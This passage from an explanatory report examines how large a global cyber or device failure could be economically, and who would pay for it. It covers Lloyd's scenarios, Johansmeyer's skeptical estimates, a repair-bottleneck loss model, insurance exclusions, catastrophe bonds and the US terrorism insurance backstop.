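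Dividing the two estimates by the 8.5 million machines that crashed gives about $200 and $635 per machine. These per-machine figures are poor guides to the value of an ordinary device, because many of the machines ran airlines, banks and hospitals.

### Lloyd's trillion-dollar scenarios

Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyber attack on a major payment system. They estimated the loss of economic output in 107 countries over five years, at three levels of severity.

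| Severity | Five-year loss | Stated chance within five years | Lloyd's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion, inferred from the average | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years |

The widely quoted loss of $3.5 trillion is the average of the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. It equals roughly 0.7 per cent of world output over five years. The three probabilities add up to 3.94 per cent, and multiplying this by $3.5 trillion gives Lloyd's expected loss of about $140 billion.

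The stated chances do not match their labels. An event that happens once in 30 years has a 3.3 per cent chance of happening in one year and about a 16 per cent chance of happening within five. If the percentages are yearly chances, the expected loss over five years is closer to $700 billion.

An earlier Lloyd's study, from 2015, estimated that a cyber attack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer is skeptical of such predictions because they rely heavily on extrapolation from very little data.

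### The case that the danger is overestimated

Johansmeyer collected estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The events cost about $356 billion in total, slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. About 82 per cent of the losses came from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion per event. He concludes that economies can absorb such losses and that governments should put more effort into recovery.

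He acknowledges that his data are poor. Many of the estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and those for eight events come from a single firm, mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear. The only source for one virus gave a range of $250 million to "several billion", and he chose $1 billion.

If the old estimates are too high, past losses were even smaller than he thinks, which strengthens his main conclusion. But the early peak may then be partly exaggerated, so his claim that losses have fallen since 2004 would be weaker.

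Johansmeyer also argues, in War on the Rocks, that cyber damage is limited because people can reverse it. A hurricane leaves tens of thousands of separate places to repair, while one fix may restore many computers. This is a good argument about most malware, but it does not apply to bricked hardware or to keys stored in fuses, because each affected device would need its own repair or replacement, as many of Viasat's modems did.

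CyberCube's research partly supports both sides. CyberCube found that few incidents have caused insurers major losses, but that near misses could plausibly have caused far larger ones, according to InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*. CyberCube sells catastrophe models, so it benefits if insurers worry about catastrophes. Johansmeyer works in reinsurance and wants investors to put more money into cyber insurance. He complained in Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Convergence 2025* that talk of cyber war was "scaring the hell out of capital".

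### Ten billion devices at $20 a day

The following case is only an illustration. Suppose the world has ten billion devices, and each day without one costs $20. If 10 per cent of them stop for three days, the loss is

1 billion × $20 × 3 = $60 billion.

If all of them stop for 30 days, it is

10 billion × $20 × 30 = $6 trillion.

The first figure is a reasonable rough estimate, because people can borrow a phone, use another shop or catch up on work the following week. The second figure is much less reliable, because it assumes that the thirtieth day without any devices costs no more per device than the first day without a few. It also implies a loss of $200 billion a day, which would leave more than a third of the world economy running with every device stopped.

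When payments, power, transport and repair stop together, each outage makes the others harder to fix. A technician needs electricity, fuel, spare parts and a way to receive instructions, and the parts supplier needs to be paid. Hospitals and shops can manage for a few days on stored fuel and goods. After that, the harm grows quickly and includes deaths, which lost output does not measure.

Losses can also spread through banks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites research showing that an attack on the five most active American banks would affect about a third of the country's wholesale payments by value. It also describes "cyber runs", in which people lose confidence in a bank after an attack and rush to withdraw their money.

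Slower repair alone can make losses grow much faster than the number of failed devices. Suppose each failed device still costs $20 a day, however many fail. Technicians could repair 5 per cent of all devices a day if everything else worked, but their output falls in proportion to the share of devices still working.

| Devices that fail at first | Days until all work again | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
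| 10% | 3 | $33 billion |
| 50% | 15 | $840 billion |
| 90% | 48 | $5.8 trillion |
| 99% | 95 | $15 trillion |
| 100% | Repair never starts | No limit in this model |

If 90 per cent of devices fail instead of 10 per cent, the loss is about 180 times as large, although only nine times as many devices have failed. In the last row's scenario, technicians would need equipment that did not depend on the failed root. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the pattern is a reason to divide devices among independent roots.

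### Who would pay

Insurers, including foreign ones, collected about $9.46 billion in premiums for American cyber cover in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). The $60 billion loss in the smaller example would exceed six years of premiums at that level.

Insurers protect themselves partly by excluding some losses from their policies. After NotPetya, insurers of the American drug maker Merck refused to pay, citing war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the wording concerned traditional warfare, and the last of them settled in January 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of public electricity, telephone or internet networks, and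 losses caused by government orders.

Insurance exclusions could leave a firm without cover for a state's attack on a shared root, the blackout that followed and a regulator's order to shut down the chips. These exclusions keep insurers solvent enough to pay ordinary claims, but leave the largest losses with the victims.

Insurers can also pass risk to reinsurers. They hand over about half of their cyber premiums to do so, a far larger share than in other kinds of insurance, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an industry research body. Another option is a catastrophe bond, in which investors put money into a separate account and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it to the insurer if a defined disaster happens. The British insurer Beazley arranged the first one for cyber losses in January 2023, for $45 million.

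In 2026 such bonds were still a small addition to ordinary reinsurance. A Geneva Association summary cites a study finding that even cautiously forecast growth in cyber insurance would require five times as much capital. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the world's stock markets. A failure of every device would move them, and investors would lose money on their shares and bonds at the same time.

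Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, and the London School of Economics argued in September 2026 that extreme cyber losses "by definition" exceed what private companies can bear. They want governments, insurers and capital markets to share the risk (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). Johansmeyer thinks this kind of state backstop would be hasty because past losses have been small.

The closest American model is the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government shares insurers' losses above a threshold if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, which no Secretary has ever done. The programme expires at the end of 2027. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that by 29 September 2026 the House and the Senate had passed different bills to extend it.

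The federal program under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) would not cover an accident like CrowdStrike's, and existing law caps its payments at $100 billion a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewing the program but described cyber risk as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

The case for public insurance is stronger if the government requires every device to use a shared root. Firms could not avoid the risk by choosing another supplier, and the government would control much of the security. Public money would compensate victims, but it would not speed up repairs if factories and transport had stopped.

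### Estimating an event without a precedent

Past experience puts only a loose limit on the chance of a worldwide failure. If an event has not happened in 28 years, its yearly chance could still be about 10 per cent, because an event with that yearly chance has about a 5 per cent chance of not happening in 28 years. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without the event. This calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, whereas a root of trust shared by every device would be new.

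Extrapolating from smaller events does not give a reliable estimate of how often a very large loss would occur. Johansmeyer lists 24 losses above $800 million in 27 years. If the chance of exceeding a given loss is inversely proportional to its size, a loss above $6 trillion should happen about once in 8,400 years. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the size, such a loss should happen about once in 97 years. The largest loss on the list is $73 billion, so we can't tell from it which rule holds for losses 80 times larger.

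A model is more useful for comparing designs, because it can show whether a second root or a faster repair would reduce the loss more, even if nobody knows the chance of failure. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* treats its probabilities as assumptions, not estimates of how often real providers fail.

Better measurements of recovery times would probably improve cost estimates most. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on assumptions about recovery. A regulator could disable a few thousand devices of different kinds, time the repairs, and repeat the test without the usual phone network or payment system. The difference in repair times would show how much repairs depend on such systems.

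A map of shared suppliers would show which devices could fail together. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) warns that a clear map of the links between insured firms may be impossible to obtain. A partial map could still show, for example, that five apparently separate makers used one key vault. It would also help attackers choose a target, so a regulator would have to restrict access.

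Near misses provide evidence about disasters that have not happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. These disclosures should include cases that did little damage, such as eMudhra's guessable keys, and record how many devices were exposed, for how long, and what prevented worse harm. If a regulator found 20 near misses in ten years and judged that each had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster, it would expect one disaster every 25 years. The 1 in 50 figure would still be a judgement, but other experts could examine the cases and dispute it.
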